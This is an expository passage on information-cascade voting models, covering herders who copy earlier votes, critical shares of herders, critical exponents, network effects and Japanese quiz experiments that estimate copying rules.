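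Nonlinear copying can also produce a true transition in a large population whose members keep revising their choices, as Kirman's ants do. *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (2025) covers agents who sometimes switch at random and otherwise follow their neighbours. As copying becomes more nonlinear, the population can pass through an Ising transition from an even split to a lasting majority. At some levels of random switching, a further increase in nonlinearity brings back the even split, and at others no majority ever forms.

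### Three sources from anywhere in the record

People often learn about others' choices from friends or well-known figures, not just from whoever chose last. In *Information cascade on networks*, Hisakado and Mori (2015) mention the 1973 run on the Toyokawa credit union in Japan, which a false rumour set off. They therefore let each voter consult r earlier voters from the whole record, with each consultation forming a link in a network of voters.

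In the simplest case, a *random graph*, a herder is equally likely to see the vote of any earlier voter. The r votes that a herder sees are then a random sample of all earlier votes, as the 2011 approximation assumed. (A herder might draw the same voter twice, but this rarely happens when there are many earlier voters.) The equation z = (1 − p)q + pΩ(z) is therefore correct here, although it fails when herders see the latest r votes.

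Three sources give the majority-of-three rule described earlier. Its slope at an even split is 3/2, so p_c is 2/3 for q = 1/2. With five sources the slope is 15/8 and p_c is 8/15. As the number of sources grows, p_c approaches zero, the value for digital herders who see all earlier votes.

A wrong majority can therefore last when each voter sees three randomly chosen earlier votes, but not when each voter sees only the latest 101. A random sample can include votes from any time, so an early majority continues to influence voters however long the line gets.

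Access to old votes also makes more votes correct. With q = 0.6 and 78 percent herders, just below p_c, lines where herders see three randomly chosen earlier votes end with almost 90 percent of votes correct, compared with 66 percent where they see the latest three. The random sample reflects the accumulated votes of all independents, while the latest three votes often show a temporary wrong majority.

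### Popular sources

In many real networks, some members, called *hubs*, have far more links than others. The *Barabási–Albert model* explains hubs by assuming that newcomers prefer to link to members who already have many links. In the voting version, a voter's chance of being consulted is proportional to their number of links, counting both the people they consulted and the people who later consulted them.

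One might expect hubs to make wrong majorities easier to sustain, but Hisakado and Mori found that p_c stays the same. To see why, let y be the share of all links that belong to people who voted correctly. Each newcomer makes r consultations, and each of these adds a link to the newcomer and another to the source. The links of the sources go to correct voters in proportion y, because that is how newcomers choose their sources. The newcomer's own links go to the correct side with probability (1 − p)q + pΩ(y). For y to stay constant,

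2ry = ry + r[(1 − p)q + pΩ(y)],

which reduces to y = (1 − p)q + pΩ(y), the same equation as for the random graph. Popularity brings a voter more attention whether the vote was right or wrong, so on average it favours neither option.

Popularity does make the share settle more slowly, because half of each newcomer's links go to existing voters and only reproduce the current value of y. If the response function has slope m at a stable point, the speed of settling now depends on (1 + m)/2 rather than m. Since (1 + m)/2 is above 1/2 whenever there are herders, the share always settles slowly and the super-normal transition disappears. For q = 1/2, r = 3 and 20 percent herders, reducing the variance to a tenth takes ten times as many votes in the random graph and 27 times as many in the Barabási–Albert network.

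A *fitness model* makes hubs even larger by multiplying each voter's links by a fixed personal weight. If the weights vary strongly enough, a few voters attract a large part of all attention. That makes averaging over many voters harder to justify, so simulations matter more. *Information cascade on networks* includes simulations of 32,000 votes with three and nine sources. The critical share appeared to be the same in the random graph, the Barabási–Albert network and two fitness models, one of which had these dominant hubs. There was no transition when voters saw only the latest r votes. Hisakado and Mori concluded that hubs have only a limited influence on voters.

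### From recent votes to hubs

Hisakado, Nakayama and Mori (2024), in *Information cascade on networks and phase transitions*, connect these cases with a single parameter, ω. Each voter starts with popularity r, which changes by ω each time a later voter uses them as a source. Setting ω = 1 gives the Barabási–Albert model and ω = 0 gives the random graph, although the paper's abstract lists these two the other way round. If ω is negative, a voter loses popularity each time they are used as a source. With r = 3 and ω = −1/2, for example, a voter can be a source at most six times. At ω = −1, only recent voters have any popularity left, and Hisakado and colleagues identify this case with the window of the latest r votes.

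The critical share is the same for every ω above −1, for the reason given above. The slope that determines the speed becomes

(ω + m)/(1 + ω),

so a larger ω slows the line down. The results for three sources and q = 1/2 are:

| How a herder's three sources come about | ω | Information cascade transition | Speed of settling below p_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest three votes | −1 | none | normal |
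| Any earlier voter, at most six times each | −1/2 | p = 2/3 | slow above p = 1/2 |
| Any earlier voter with equal chances | 0 | p = 2/3 | slow above p = 1/3 |
| Preference for voters with many links | 1 | p = 2/3 | always slow |

Hisakado and colleagues also qualify the earlier conclusion about hubs. For q above 1/2, mean accuracy drops suddenly at p_c because some lines already end in the bad equilibrium there, and the drop is larger when ω is larger. The first voters are the most likely to become hubs, and later herders keep consulting them, so early mistakes have more influence. As ω grows without limit, nearly all attention goes to the first few voters. Hisakado and colleagues' lower bound for accuracy is then (1 − p)q + p/2, which is the accuracy if every herder tossed a coin. Herders who copy a few early independents would do better.

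In simulations with r = 3 and q = 0.6, accuracy was highest for ω just above −1. Herders there could still draw on old votes, but no voter could become a large hub. At ω = −1, the transition disappeared, but accuracy was lower.

In all these networks, a voter gains popularity by being consulted, even if the newcomer then votes the other way. M, Podder and Roy (2026), in *A model of opinion dynamics evolving via a preferential attachment mechanism*, study a line in which voters gain popularity only when a newcomer consults them and agrees with them. Each newcomer samples k earlier voters, where k can stay fixed or grow with the line, and responds to the sample according to a general function. Voters also have a basic popularity β, so those with no followers can still be consulted.

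Popularity no longer treats the two options alike under this rule, because sources who agree with most of the sample tend to gain followers and the others tend not to. The argument for an unchanged p_c therefore fails. For digital herders with three sources and independents who guess, a calculation like the one above gives

p_c = (2/3) × β/(1 + β).

If β is very large, all earlier voters are about equally likely to serve as sources, and p_c is close to 2/3, as in the random graph. With β = 1, p_c is only 1/3, so a lasting majority for one option needs half as many herders as when popularity doesn't depend on agreement.

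## Is it the same kind of phase transition as the one in a magnet?

Two systems can share an equation and still change differently at their critical points, so physicists compare phase transitions by their *critical exponents*. Near a continuous transition, the order parameter usually grows as a power β of the distance from the critical point. (This β is unrelated to the chance of the good equilibrium, also written β in the formulas above.) When the distance doubles, the order parameter doubles if β = 1 but grows by only about 41 percent if β = 1/2, the value for the all-to-all magnet. Other exponents describe how far correlations reach near the critical point and how fast they fade at it.

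Systems with the same exponents form a *universality class*. According to Hinrichsen's *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* (2000), experimentalists introduced the idea after finding the same behaviour in apparently unrelated materials. The exponents usually depend on a system's symmetries and number of dimensions, not on the details of its interactions. The Ising model has β = 1/8 on a two-dimensional grid, about 0.33 on a three-dimensional one and 1/2 when all spins interact equally.

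With digital herders, the transition has critical exponent β = 1, so it is not in the magnet's universality class. Herders with a smooth copying rule give the magnet's value, β = 1/2, but only if the independents guess.

### The influence of the first vote

Mori and Hisakado (2014), in *Finite-size scaling analysis of binary stochastic processes and universality classes*, compare lines that begin with a correct vote and lines that begin with a wrong one. Let C(t) be the difference this makes to the vote cast t places later:

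C(t) = P(vote t + 1 correct, if vote 1 was correct) − P(vote t + 1 correct, if vote 1 was wrong).

This is the covariance of the two votes divided by the variance of the first. As the number of votes grows, it approaches a limit, c, which measures the lasting influence of the first vote and is the alternative order parameter described earlier.

The models described so far differ in how C(t) behaves:

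- In Pólya's urn with one ball of each colour, C(t) is always 1/3. A later ball matches the first with probability 2/3, however late it comes.
- With 90 percent analog herders, 10 percent independents and no seed votes, C(t) is still 0.47 after 1,000 votes and 0.24 after a million. It falls as tᵖ⁻¹, so c is zero.
- If herders see only the previous vote, C(t) = pᵗ, which fades much faster.
- In the simple urn model of rational cascades, Hino and colleagues find c = q(1 − q)/(q² + (1 − q)²). For q = 2/3 this is 0.4. Like the variance of Z in that model, it stays positive for every q below 1.

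### Digital herders near the critical share

With infallible independents (q = 1), c takes only a few lines to derive. If the first vote is correct, so is every later one. Suppose instead that it is wrong and that p is above 1/2, and let W be the chance that the wrong majority then lasts forever. By the gambler's ruin formula, the wrong lead never returns to a tie with probability 2 − 1/p. Otherwise it does return, and the next vote is wrong with probability p/2, which restores the lead of one. If that vote is correct, the correct option leads forever. Hence

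W = (2 − 1/p) + (1/p − 1)(p/2)W, so W = (4p − 2)/(p(1 + p)).

In a lasting wrong majority, a vote is wrong with probability p, because only herders vote wrongly. Therefore c = pW, or

c = (4p − 2)/(1 + p) for p above 1/2.

For p up to 1/2, a wrong majority never lasts and c is zero. Just above 1/2, c grows in proportion to p − 1/2, from 0.026 at p = 0.51 to 0.053 at p = 0.52, so the critical exponent β is 1.

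The result extends to fallible independents. In terms of the earlier escape chances e₊ and e₋, and the chance h of a correct vote at a tie,

c = p e₊e₋ / (he₊ + (1 − h)e₋).

Mori and Hisakado obtain an equivalent formula by following the line's crossings from one side to the other. Near p_c, e₋ is proportional to p − p_c and everything else in the formula stays positive, so β is exactly 1 for every q above 1/2. If independents guess (q = 1/2), p_c is zero and the formula becomes c = 2p²/(1 + p), which gives β = 2.

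Mori and Hisakado also relate c to the older order parameter, the variance of Z. They assume that two late votes have the same covariance as the first vote and a late one, which would make Var(Z) equal to c times the variance of the first vote. The exact solution for q = 1 that Hisakado and Mori found in 2011 contradicts this. At p = 0.8, for example, Var(Z) is 0.142 and the product is 0.160. In general, Var(Z) is 2p/(1 + p) times the product, so the two are equal only when everyone is a herder. Because this factor is nonzero at the critical point, where it equals 2/3, both order parameters vanish there with the same β.

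### The exponents ν and α

Away from the critical point, C(t) approaches its limit roughly as e^(−t/ξ), where ξ is the *correlation length*, counted in votes. For q = 1,

ξ = −1/log √(4p(1 − p)).

ξ is 49 votes at p = 0.4, 199 at p = 0.45 and about 5,000 at p = 0.49. Halving the distance from the critical point quadruples ξ. In general ξ grows as the distance to the power −ν, so ν = 2. This is because drift must overcome chance. If a wrong lead shrinks by an average of x per vote, the drift over t votes is xt, while random fluctuations are of order √t. The drift exceeds the fluctuations only after about 1/x² votes.

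At the critical point there is no drift, and C(t) falls as t^(−α) with α = 1/2. Suppose many lines start with one wrong vote, and count a lead as zero once it has returned to a tie. The average lead stays at one vote because the steps are fair. But leads that have not returned to a tie after t votes are typically of order √t, so only a fraction of order 1/√t of the lines can still have one. For q = 1, C(t) is about 0.53/√t, which is 0.053 after 100 votes and 0.0053 after 10,000.

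The three exponents satisfy

β = αν,

here 1 = 1/2 × 2. Just above p_c, C(t) at first falls as t^(−α), as it would at the critical point. It levels off after about ξ votes, so c is of order ξ^(−α). Since ξ varies as the distance to the power −ν, c varies as the distance to the power αν.

This argument assumes that near p_c, C(t) is t^(−α) times some function of t/ξ alone. *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (Mori and Hisakado, 2015) works out this function for q = 1. After adjustment of its two scales, the function also fits the paper's calculations for q = 0.6, in sequences of 10,000 to 100,000 votes.

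The value of β is exact for all q above 1/2, and for q = 1 the other two exponents follow from an exact count of paths. For smaller q, the random-walk argument for α is heuristic, because the correct option can lose its lead again. Mori and Hisakado argue that this happens too rarely to matter, and their calculations for q = 0.6 and q = 0.8 agree with ν = 2 and α = 1/2. A similar heuristic argument, also consistent with their numbers, suggests that the variance of z falls only as t^(−1/2) at p_c, so that reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many votes.

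### From finite lines to infinite ones

A calculation can cover only a finite number of votes, and a small C(t) may still be falling. *Finite-size scaling* addresses this by comparing lines of different lengths. Mori and Hisakado define the reach of the first vote's influence in a line of t votes as

R(t) = √(Σ s²C(s) / Σ C(s)), summed over s from 0 to t − 1.

The ratio R(t)/t then has a different limit in each phase. If C(s) levels off above zero, the ratio approaches 1/√3, or about 0.58. If C(s) falls as s^(−1/2), it approaches 1/√5, or about 0.45. If C(s) falls exponentially, R(t) stops growing and the ratio approaches zero.

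Doubling the line of voters shows which way the ratio is moving, even if the line is too short for the ratio to reach its limit. This doubling test located p_c to within one percent. Mori and Hisakado computed the probability of every possible vote count, one vote at a time, so their results contain no sampling error.

For analog herders, the ratio instead approaches √(p/(p + 2)) as the line grows, and this limit varies smoothly with p. Correlations look the same at every length, whatever the share of herders. This property is called *scale invariance*, and digital herders show it only at p_c.

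### Transitions into absorbing states

An *absorbing state* is one that a system can enter but never leave. Hinrichsen's example is an infectious disease. Infected people recover or infect their neighbours, and once nobody is infected, the disease cannot return. It always dies out at low infection rates but may survive forever at high ones. In a very large population, a continuous transition separates the two cases.

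With infallible independents, a correct majority is absorbing, because nobody votes wrongly after the correct option takes the lead. A wrong majority is like the disease, which cannot return once it has died out. After many votes, C(t) is approximately p times the chance that the wrong majority survives. *Nonequilibrium Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* (2007) distinguishes two order parameters for such transitions, the density of activity and the probability of survival, and the voting model's c corresponds to the second.

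Dickman, Fontenele Araujo and ben-Avraham explain in *Variable survival exponents in history-dependent random walks* that the same mathematics describes a random walker next to an absorbing wall. The chance that the walker survives falls exponentially if it drifts towards the wall, approaches a positive value if it drifts away, and falls as t^(−1/2) if it has no drift. They add that the analogy between the walker and an absorbing-state transition is exact for *compact directed percolation*, a model in which the active region is a solid block with randomly moving edges. When one edge is fixed, the width of the block behaves like the lead of the wrong option.

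Digital herders therefore have the same survival exponents as this special model. Most absorbing-state transitions, including those in simple epidemic models, belong to a different class, ordinary *directed percolation*. Hinrichsen notes that nobody has solved that class exactly, even in one dimension.

α = 1/2 requires the odds of each step to depend only on which option leads. Dickman and colleagues describe walks with a longer memory, in which an obstacle marks the farthest point reached so far and sometimes turns the walker back. If the obstacle turns the walker back with probability b and moves ahead at every encounter, the survival exponent rises to (1 + b)/2.

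The relation β = αν does not hold for every absorbing-state transition either. For the model in *Simplest nonequilibrium phase transition into an absorbing state* (2009), the relation predicts a survival exponent of 1/4, but simulations gave about 0.15. For digital herders, the exact solution at q = 1 confirms the relation.

### Groups of votes as single votes

*Renormalization* is the standard explanation of why different systems share the same exponents. It replaces groups of neighbouring spins with single spins and tracks how the parameters of the model change. Small-scale details that disappear in this process can't affect the exponents. Mori and Hisakado apply the idea to digital herders who see the latest r votes, where r is odd:

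1. Divide the line into blocks of r votes.
2. Let all herders in a block follow the majority of the previous block. This changes the model slightly, since a herder would otherwise see some votes from his or her own block.
3. Replace each block with a single vote for its majority.

The result is a new line in which each block sees only the block before it. Its parameters q_r and p_r follow from the switching rates a and b that Hisakado and Mori used for finite windows:

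q_r = a/(a + b) and p_r = 1 − a − b.

Starting from q = 0.6 and p = 0.5, blocks of five votes give q_r = 0.74 and p_r = 0.78, and blocks of 21 give q_r = 0.96 and p_r = 0.97. As the blocks get larger, each block's majority almost always matches the previous one's. If p is only 0.1, which is below p_c, very large blocks lower p_r instead. With 1,001 votes per block, p_r is about 0.006 and q_r is almost 1, so nearly every block has a correct majority whatever the previous one chose.

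The transformation has five *fixed points*, pairs of q and p that it leaves unchanged.

| Fixed point (q, p) | Behaviour of the blocks | Starting values that lead there as r grows |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | always correct | q above 1/2, p below p_c |
| (1, 1) | always repeat the previous block | q above 1/2, p above p_c |
| (1, 1/2) | critical | q above 1/2, p equal to p_c |
| (1/2, 1) | always repeat the previous block | q = 1/2, some herders |
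| (1/2, 0) | coin tosses | q = 1/2, no herders |

Mori and Hisakado list (1/2, 1) as stable, but by their own formulas it is stable only if q is exactly 1/2, because any advantage the independents have grows when votes are grouped into blocks.

At p_c, a vote cast against a wrong majority has a 1/2 chance of being correct. The majority of a block of such votes also has a 1/2 chance of being correct, so the system stays critical when votes are grouped into blocks. As the blocks grow, the chances of a correct block vote under a right and a wrong majority approach (1, 1/2) for every q above 1/2. This suggests why the exponents don't depend on q, and why the solvable case of infallible independents represents the others.

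The transformation also gives an estimate of ν. Close to (1, 1/2), it multiplies a small distance of p from 1/2 by about √(2r/π) when r is large. The correlation length, counted in blocks, shrinks by a factor of r. Because the distance grows by a factor of order √r while the length shrinks by a factor of r, the estimate approaches the exact value, ν = 2, as r goes to infinity. It is poor for small blocks (2.7 for three votes and 2.2 for 101). Mori and Hisakado's printed formula for the multiplier contains a stray factor of e, which doesn't change the limit.

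When the window size r is fixed, there is no transition below p = 1, but the correlation length grows without limit as p approaches 1. For digital herders it grows as (1 − p) to the power −(r + 1)/2, because overturning a unanimous window takes (r + 1)/2 contrary independents. Calculations for r = 7 match the predicted power of −4. For analog herders the power is −1 for every r.

### Smooth herders when independents guess

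In their 2015 paper, Mori and Hisakado use the smooth tanh rule, for which the long-run lean solves the magnet's equation, m = tanh(Km + h). When the field h is zero, which corresponds to independents who guess, the transition is at K = 1.

At that point the first vote's influence fades extremely slowly. For small m, tanh m is close to m − m³/3. With the logarithm of the number of votes as time, the magnet's equation of motion then becomes

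dm/d(log t) = −m³/3.

The solution and C(t) both fall as (log t)^(−1/2). Between a million and a trillion votes, C(t) falls by 29 percent. For digital herders at p_c, it would fall by a factor of 1,000.

Below K = 1, C(t) falls as t^(K−1), which equals e^(−(1−K) log t). With time measured as log t, the correlation length is therefore 1/(1 − K), so ν is 1. Above K = 1, c grows as the square root of K − 1, like the gap between the two equilibria, so β is 1/2. The relation between the exponents holds again, since 1/2 = 1/2 × 1.

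| | Digital herders, q above 1/2 | Smooth herders, q = 1/2 | All-to-all magnet, no field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of time | number of votes | logarithm of the number of votes | ordinary time |
| Growth of the order parameter, β | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Growth of the correlation length, ν | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fading at the critical point, α | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Mori and Hisakado write c as the gap between the good and bad equilibrium shares multiplied by how much a correct first vote raises the chance of the good equilibrium. The values of β differ because a different factor vanishes at the critical point for each kind of herder. For digital herders, the first vote stops affecting the outcome at p_c, while the gap equals p and stays positive. For smooth herders, the gap vanishes, although the first vote still affects which side of an even split the line ends up on.

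The evidence for the smooth case was at first heuristic and numerical. The derivation of α replaces the average of m³ with the cube of the average, and Mori and Hisakado checked the result numerically for sequences of three million votes. They also found the same behaviour when herders follow the majority of three randomly chosen earlier votes, which suggests the exact shape of a smooth rule doesn't matter.

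Nakayama and Mori later derived β = 1/2 analytically by treating the randomness of the votes as small and constant in strength. Their formula for C(t) near the critical point agreed with calculations for a million votes under the tanh rule. For a second, cubic rule, the formula fit only after they stretched the time scale by a factor of 1.35. A million votes were too few to show the transition directly, because C(t) had not come close to its limit.

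### When the independents know something

If the independents are right more often than not, the transition is discontinuous for smooth herders. Their lines can settle at the touchpoint where the bad equilibrium first appears, so c jumps from zero to a positive value. Lines of digital herders can't settle at their touchpoint, so c rises continuously from zero.

Mori and Hisakado estimate the size of the jump by extrapolation. At the critical coupling, c is about 0.5 for a weak field of h = 0.1 and about 0.6 for h = 0.5. C(t) approaches these limits only as 1/log t and is still about 10 percent above them after five million votes. Nakayama and Mori tried to extend their formula to a weak field, but the extended formula didn't match their numerical results.

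The all-to-all magnet has no equilibrium transition in a field, so there are no exponents to compare. Mori and Hisakado expect a jump in experiments too, because the response curves they measured in the laboratory were asymmetric at the critical share of herders.

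## Do people copy sharply enough for the transition to occur?

The transition requires herders who copy more sharply than in proportion to the votes. Students in quiz experiments did this when they saw the answers of about twenty or more people. Copying this sharply can produce a lasting wrong majority, but most estimates suggest that about nine in ten voters must be herders for that to happen. The experiments did not show the transition, because lines of 30 to 60 people are too short.

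### The quiz

In *Phase transition to a two-peak phase in an information-cascade voting experiment*, Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2012) asked students general knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee flaps its wings more often. In 2010, 62 science students at Kitasato University answered 100 questions in two groups of 31. In 2011, 104 literature students at Hokkaido University answered 120 questions in two groups of 52. Within each group, students answered each question one after another, which produced 200 lines of 31 answers in 2010 and 240 lines of about 50 in 2011.

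Students first answered a question alone, then answered it again several times, each time seeing counts of more earlier answers. The Hokkaido students saw the latest 1, 5, 11 and 21 answers, and finally all of them. Answers were recorded separately for each condition, so a student who saw five answers saw those that earlier students had given in the five-answer condition. The Hokkaido students earned one yen (about a US cent) per correct answer on top of a fixed fee, so a careless answer cost them very little.

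*Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2011), the preprint of the same paper, includes a sample screen for a question about who composed the *Pathétique* symphony. Of 31 earlier students, 9 had chosen Tchaikovsky, the correct answer, and 22 had chosen Beethoven. A student who didn't know the answer therefore had good reason to choose Beethoven.

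### Estimating the share of herders

Mori and colleagues assume that students who know the answer always give it, and that all others are right half the time when they answer alone. The share of correct answers without any counts is then (1 − p) + p/2, so

p = 2(1 − share correct when alone).

For example, if 60 percent of people answer correctly on their own, 20 percent know the answer and 80 percent are guessing. The independents in these experiments therefore have q = 1.

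This lets experimenters set p by choosing the question, provided that a question is about equally hard for different groups. The two Hokkaido groups' shares of correct answers had a correlation of 0.82 across the 120 questions, which supports that assumption.

The correlation doesn't show that students who lack the answer guess at random, and for some questions they clearly did not. In 24 of the 240 Hokkaido lines, no more than about 35 percent of students were right when answering alone. If nobody had known any of the answers and everyone had guessed at random, only about four lines would have scored that low. Many students must have shared the same mistaken hunch, which could come from a related fact, such as Beethoven having written a piano sonata called *Pathétique*.

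Mori and colleagues left out the 60 lines in which fewer than 45 percent were right alone, but this doesn't remove hunches that point towards the correct answer. If 60 percent are right alone, a fifth may know the answer and the rest guess, or everybody may lean slightly towards it without being sure. In the second case, nobody is an independent or a herder in the model's sense.

The estimate is also imprecise. For hard questions, a line of 50 answers gives p with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

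### Wrong majorities

The table shows the 2011 results when students saw all earlier answers. The variance of the share of correct answers fell as t^(−γ) from the 20th answer on.

| Share correct when alone | Estimated share of herders, p | Lines | Wrong majorities | Exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 97% | 43 | 16 | 0.09 |
| 55–65% | 79% | 46 | 9 | 0.28 |
| 65–75% | 63% | 45 | 2 | 0.90 |
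| 75–85% | 42% | 33 | 0 | 1.43 |
| above 85% | 21% or less | 13 | 0 | not reported |

The 16 wrong majorities on the hardest questions are weak evidence of herding, because wrong majorities are common when people guess. Copying mainly made the majorities larger. Of the 240 lines, 125 ended with 35 to 65 percent correct when students answered alone, but only 27 did when students saw all earlier answers.

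The nine wrong majorities at p = 79 percent are better evidence, because all 46 lines at that value had a correct majority when the students answered alone, and copying reversed it in nine of them.

Digital herders would have done worse. The formula for infallible independents gives them about 20, 15 and 7 wrong majorities in the first three rows, even in endless lines. The shorter lines of 2010 showed the same pattern as those of 2011, with 26 wrong majorities in 52 lines at p = 98 percent, 5 in 54 at 75 percent, 1 in 33 at 49 percent, and none on easier questions.

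In the two-peak phase, γ approaches zero. Between the 20th and 50th answers, the variance fell by 73 percent for questions with p = 42 percent, but only 8 percent for the hardest questions. In 2010, γ was also 0.09 for the hardest questions.

However, a population without a transition can produce similar exponents. By the law given earlier, analog herders with infallible independents would produce exponents of 0.07, 0.41, 0.75 and 1.16 for the four values of p, from hardest to easiest, which are not far from the measured ones. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that their data alone can't establish the transition and that their case for it relies heavily on a model based on the data.

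### The measured copying rule

That model needs the herders' copying rule, which Mori and colleagues estimated by subtracting the independents. If a share y of students answer correctly after seeing a certain count, the herders among them are right with probability

(y − (1 − p))/p.

With p = 0.8 and 60 percent correct answers, for example, the herders are right half the time.

They then fitted a curve to these probabilities:

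½[1 + a tanh λ(z − ½)].

This is the tanh herder's rule with an additional factor a, which limits how far even a unanimous record can sway the herders. For the Hokkaido students who saw all earlier answers, the best fit was a = 0.761 and λ = 3.80. With these values, a herder joins a 60 percent majority with probability 0.64 and a unanimous one with probability 0.86. The theoretical papers keep λ = 3.8 but leave out a, so their herders copy more strongly.

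With a held at 0.761, λ rises with the number of visible answers. The slope at an even split is aλ/2, and copying there is sharper than proportional only if this slope exceeds 1.

| Visible answers | λ | Slope at an even split | Chance of joining a unanimous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 21 | 3.11 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| all | 3.80 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

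These students were far from digital herders, although Hisakado and Mori had concluded from an earlier quiz that almost all herders were digital. Their 2011 paper on digital herders reports 31 participants and 200 questions, probably the two Kitasato groups with 100 questions each. On average, 60 percent of participants were right when answering alone, so p was about 0.8. If the herders were digital, lines should then end with either 20 or 100 percent correct answers, and the results had peaks near both values.

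The lower peak has another likely source, because it combines questions of every difficulty. In the published Kitasato data, 31 of the 63 wrong majorities came from questions that at most 13 of 31 students answered correctly alone. Shared misconceptions could explain those wrong majorities without any sharp copying. The rule fitted to the Kitasato students was almost proportional, with a = 0.97, λ = 2.12 and a slope of 1.03. Mori and colleagues consider lines of 31 students too short to determine the rule, which also gives reason to doubt the digital reading.

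### From fifty voters to a million

Mori and colleagues put the 2011 rule into the voting model and calculated the probability of every possible count in lines of up to a million voters. For lines of 50, the model matched the observed frequency of wrong majorities well. As the lines grew longer, the variance shrank towards zero when p was below 93.4 percent and appeared to level off when p was higher. They therefore estimated p_c at 93.4 percent.

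The response function gives the same number. With infallible independents, a lasting share of correct answers must satisfy

z = (1 − p) + (p/2)[1 + a tanh λ(z − ½)].

A second stable solution appears at p = 0.934, where 35 percent of answers are correct. At p = 0.967, the estimate for the hardest questions, the good equilibrium has about 83 percent correct answers and the bad one about 24 percent.

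The critical share is so high because the independents are always right. If they only guessed, a slope of 1.45 would be enough for a transition when 69 percent of voters were herders.

The estimate of p_c depends heavily on the fitted curve. Setting a to 1 and keeping λ = 3.8 would lower it to 85 percent. The rule fitted to the Kitasato students would raise it to 99.7 percent, which would put even their hardest questions in the one-peak phase.

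### When popular answers pay less

In the ordinary quiz, a correct answer earned the same reward however many others had chosen it, so joining the majority did not reduce a herder's reward. *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2012) used *multipliers*, which made the reward depend on how many others had chosen the same answer. New groups of 57 and 63 Hokkaido students answered the same 120 questions alone, then with counts of all earlier answers, and finally with multipliers. The 2011 groups had also answered with multipliers.

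In this last condition, a correct answer earned points equal to its multiplier, (n + 1)/(C + 1), where C is the number of the n earlier students who had chosen that answer. Racetrack odds work similarly. If one of nine earlier students chose A and eight chose B, A earns 10/2 = 5 points if it is correct, while B earns 10/9, or about 1.1, if it is correct.

Consider a herder who has no idea which answer is correct and could divide one vote, with a part x going to A and the rest to B. The herder earns 5x if A is correct and 1.1(1 − x) if B is. A *max-min strategy* makes the worse of the two outcomes as good as possible. Here that means making them equal, because any other division lowers one of them. In general, the solution is

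x = (C + 1)/(n + 2),

where C is the number of earlier votes for A. In the example, x is 2/11, and the herder earns 10/11 of a point whichever answer is correct. For large n, x is simply A's share of the earlier votes, so the max-min strategy is to copy like an analog herder. The students couldn't divide their votes, but choosing A with probability x gives the same average payoff.

Mori and colleagues say that this strategy maximizes the expected return. More precisely, it maximizes the return that a herder can count on without knowing any probabilities. Someone who believed that A was correct with probability 1/2 would do better by always choosing A, because A pays more.

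The students' average behaviour was close to the max-min strategy. Herders chose each option almost exactly in proportion to its share of the votes, as long as the more popular option had no more than three quarters of them. Beyond that point, about a quarter of herders kept choosing the unpopular option, whose multiplier was then above 4. Mori and colleagues compare this to a preference for long shots in betting. It isn't clear from the averages whether each student randomized or whether some always followed the majority and others never did, so they propose letting people divide their votes to find out.

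Proportional copying reduced the number of wrong majorities, mainly on questions of medium difficulty. The table combines the new groups with those of 2011.

| Share of herders, p | Lines | Wrong majorities with fixed rewards | Wrong majorities with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 97% | 81 | 34 | 32 |
| about 79% | 97 | 15 | 8 |
| about 62% | 71 | 2 | 0 |
| below 50% | 95 | 0 | 0 |

Except on the hardest questions, herders were right less often with multipliers than with fixed rewards, because they followed large correct majorities less closely. Mori and colleagues argue that, with infallible independents, proportional copying is the only smooth rule under which herders in an endless line all end up right for every p below 1. Any departure from it creates a second stable share when p is close enough to 1.

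The multipliers always came last, after students had answered each question at least twice, so some of the difference could come from repetition. The procedure seems to affect copying in the ordinary condition too. The 2011 students went through all conditions for one question before moving to the next, while the new groups answered 60 questions alone before they saw any counts. The new groups copied more sharply, with a slope of about 2 at an even split. Mori and colleagues suspect that the earlier students remembered their previous answers and were more cautious about changing them.

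Mori and colleagues also revised the estimate of p_c, the critical share. The tanh curve had fitted poorly near an even split, so they joined the measured points with straight lines instead. For the 2011 data, this lowered the estimate from 93.4 to 86.5 percent, and the new groups gave 86.0 percent. With multipliers, the values were 96.7 and 95.7 percent. All these estimates depend on responses near an even split, where measurement errors are large, so the researchers trust only the conclusion that multipliers raise p_c.

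### Other analyses of the same answers

In *Detection of non-self-correcting nature of information cascade*, Mori, Hino and colleagues (2015) tested whether the first answer had a lasting influence in the new groups' lines of about 60. They estimated the limit of this influence, c, at 0.30 for questions that about half the students answered correctly alone, and at 0.26 for questions that about 60 percent answered correctly alone. A positive limit implies the two-peak phase. But the 60 percent questions correspond to p of about 80 percent, which is below every estimate of p_c from the copying rule.

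The limits are less certain than they look. Mori and colleagues assumed a positive limit for hard questions and a limit of zero for easy ones before fitting the curves. Their other indicator, the ratio R(t)/t, approaches 0.58 if the first answer's influence lasts, but it would still approach 0.53 with 80 percent analog herders and no lasting influence. These values are hard to tell apart with about fifty lines.

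Eguíluz, Masuda and Fernández-Gracia (2015), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Human Collectives with Binary Choices*, reanalysed the 2010 and 2011 answers without dividing the students into independents and herders. Like the rule described earlier, their Bayesian rule multiplies the odds by a fixed factor for each vote of a lead, but it also allows for a student's initial leaning. The best fit starts from a 55 percent chance of a correct answer in both years, with a factor of 1.33 for 2010 and 1.15 for 2011.

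Under this rule, a lead of 20 to 10 counts for more than a lead of 2 to 1. Under *Weber's law*, by contrast, only the percentages matter, and the voting model assumes this by keeping λ constant. Eguíluz and colleagues reject Weber's law for these data because students reacted more strongly to the same percentage when it came from more people. But this effect seemed to level off, so the law may hold for long records.

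The transition depends on how people respond to long records, where the candidate rules diverge. As the record grows, the Bayesian rule approaches that of digital herders. But Eguíluz and colleagues also compared it with five other rules, and the one that fitted best in both years approaches proportional copying. Its typical error was 0.035 in 2010 and 0.046 in 2011, compared with 0.042 and 0.059 for the Bayesian rule. Both rules describe short records fairly well, but if herders followed them, only the Bayesian rule would allow lasting wrong majorities.

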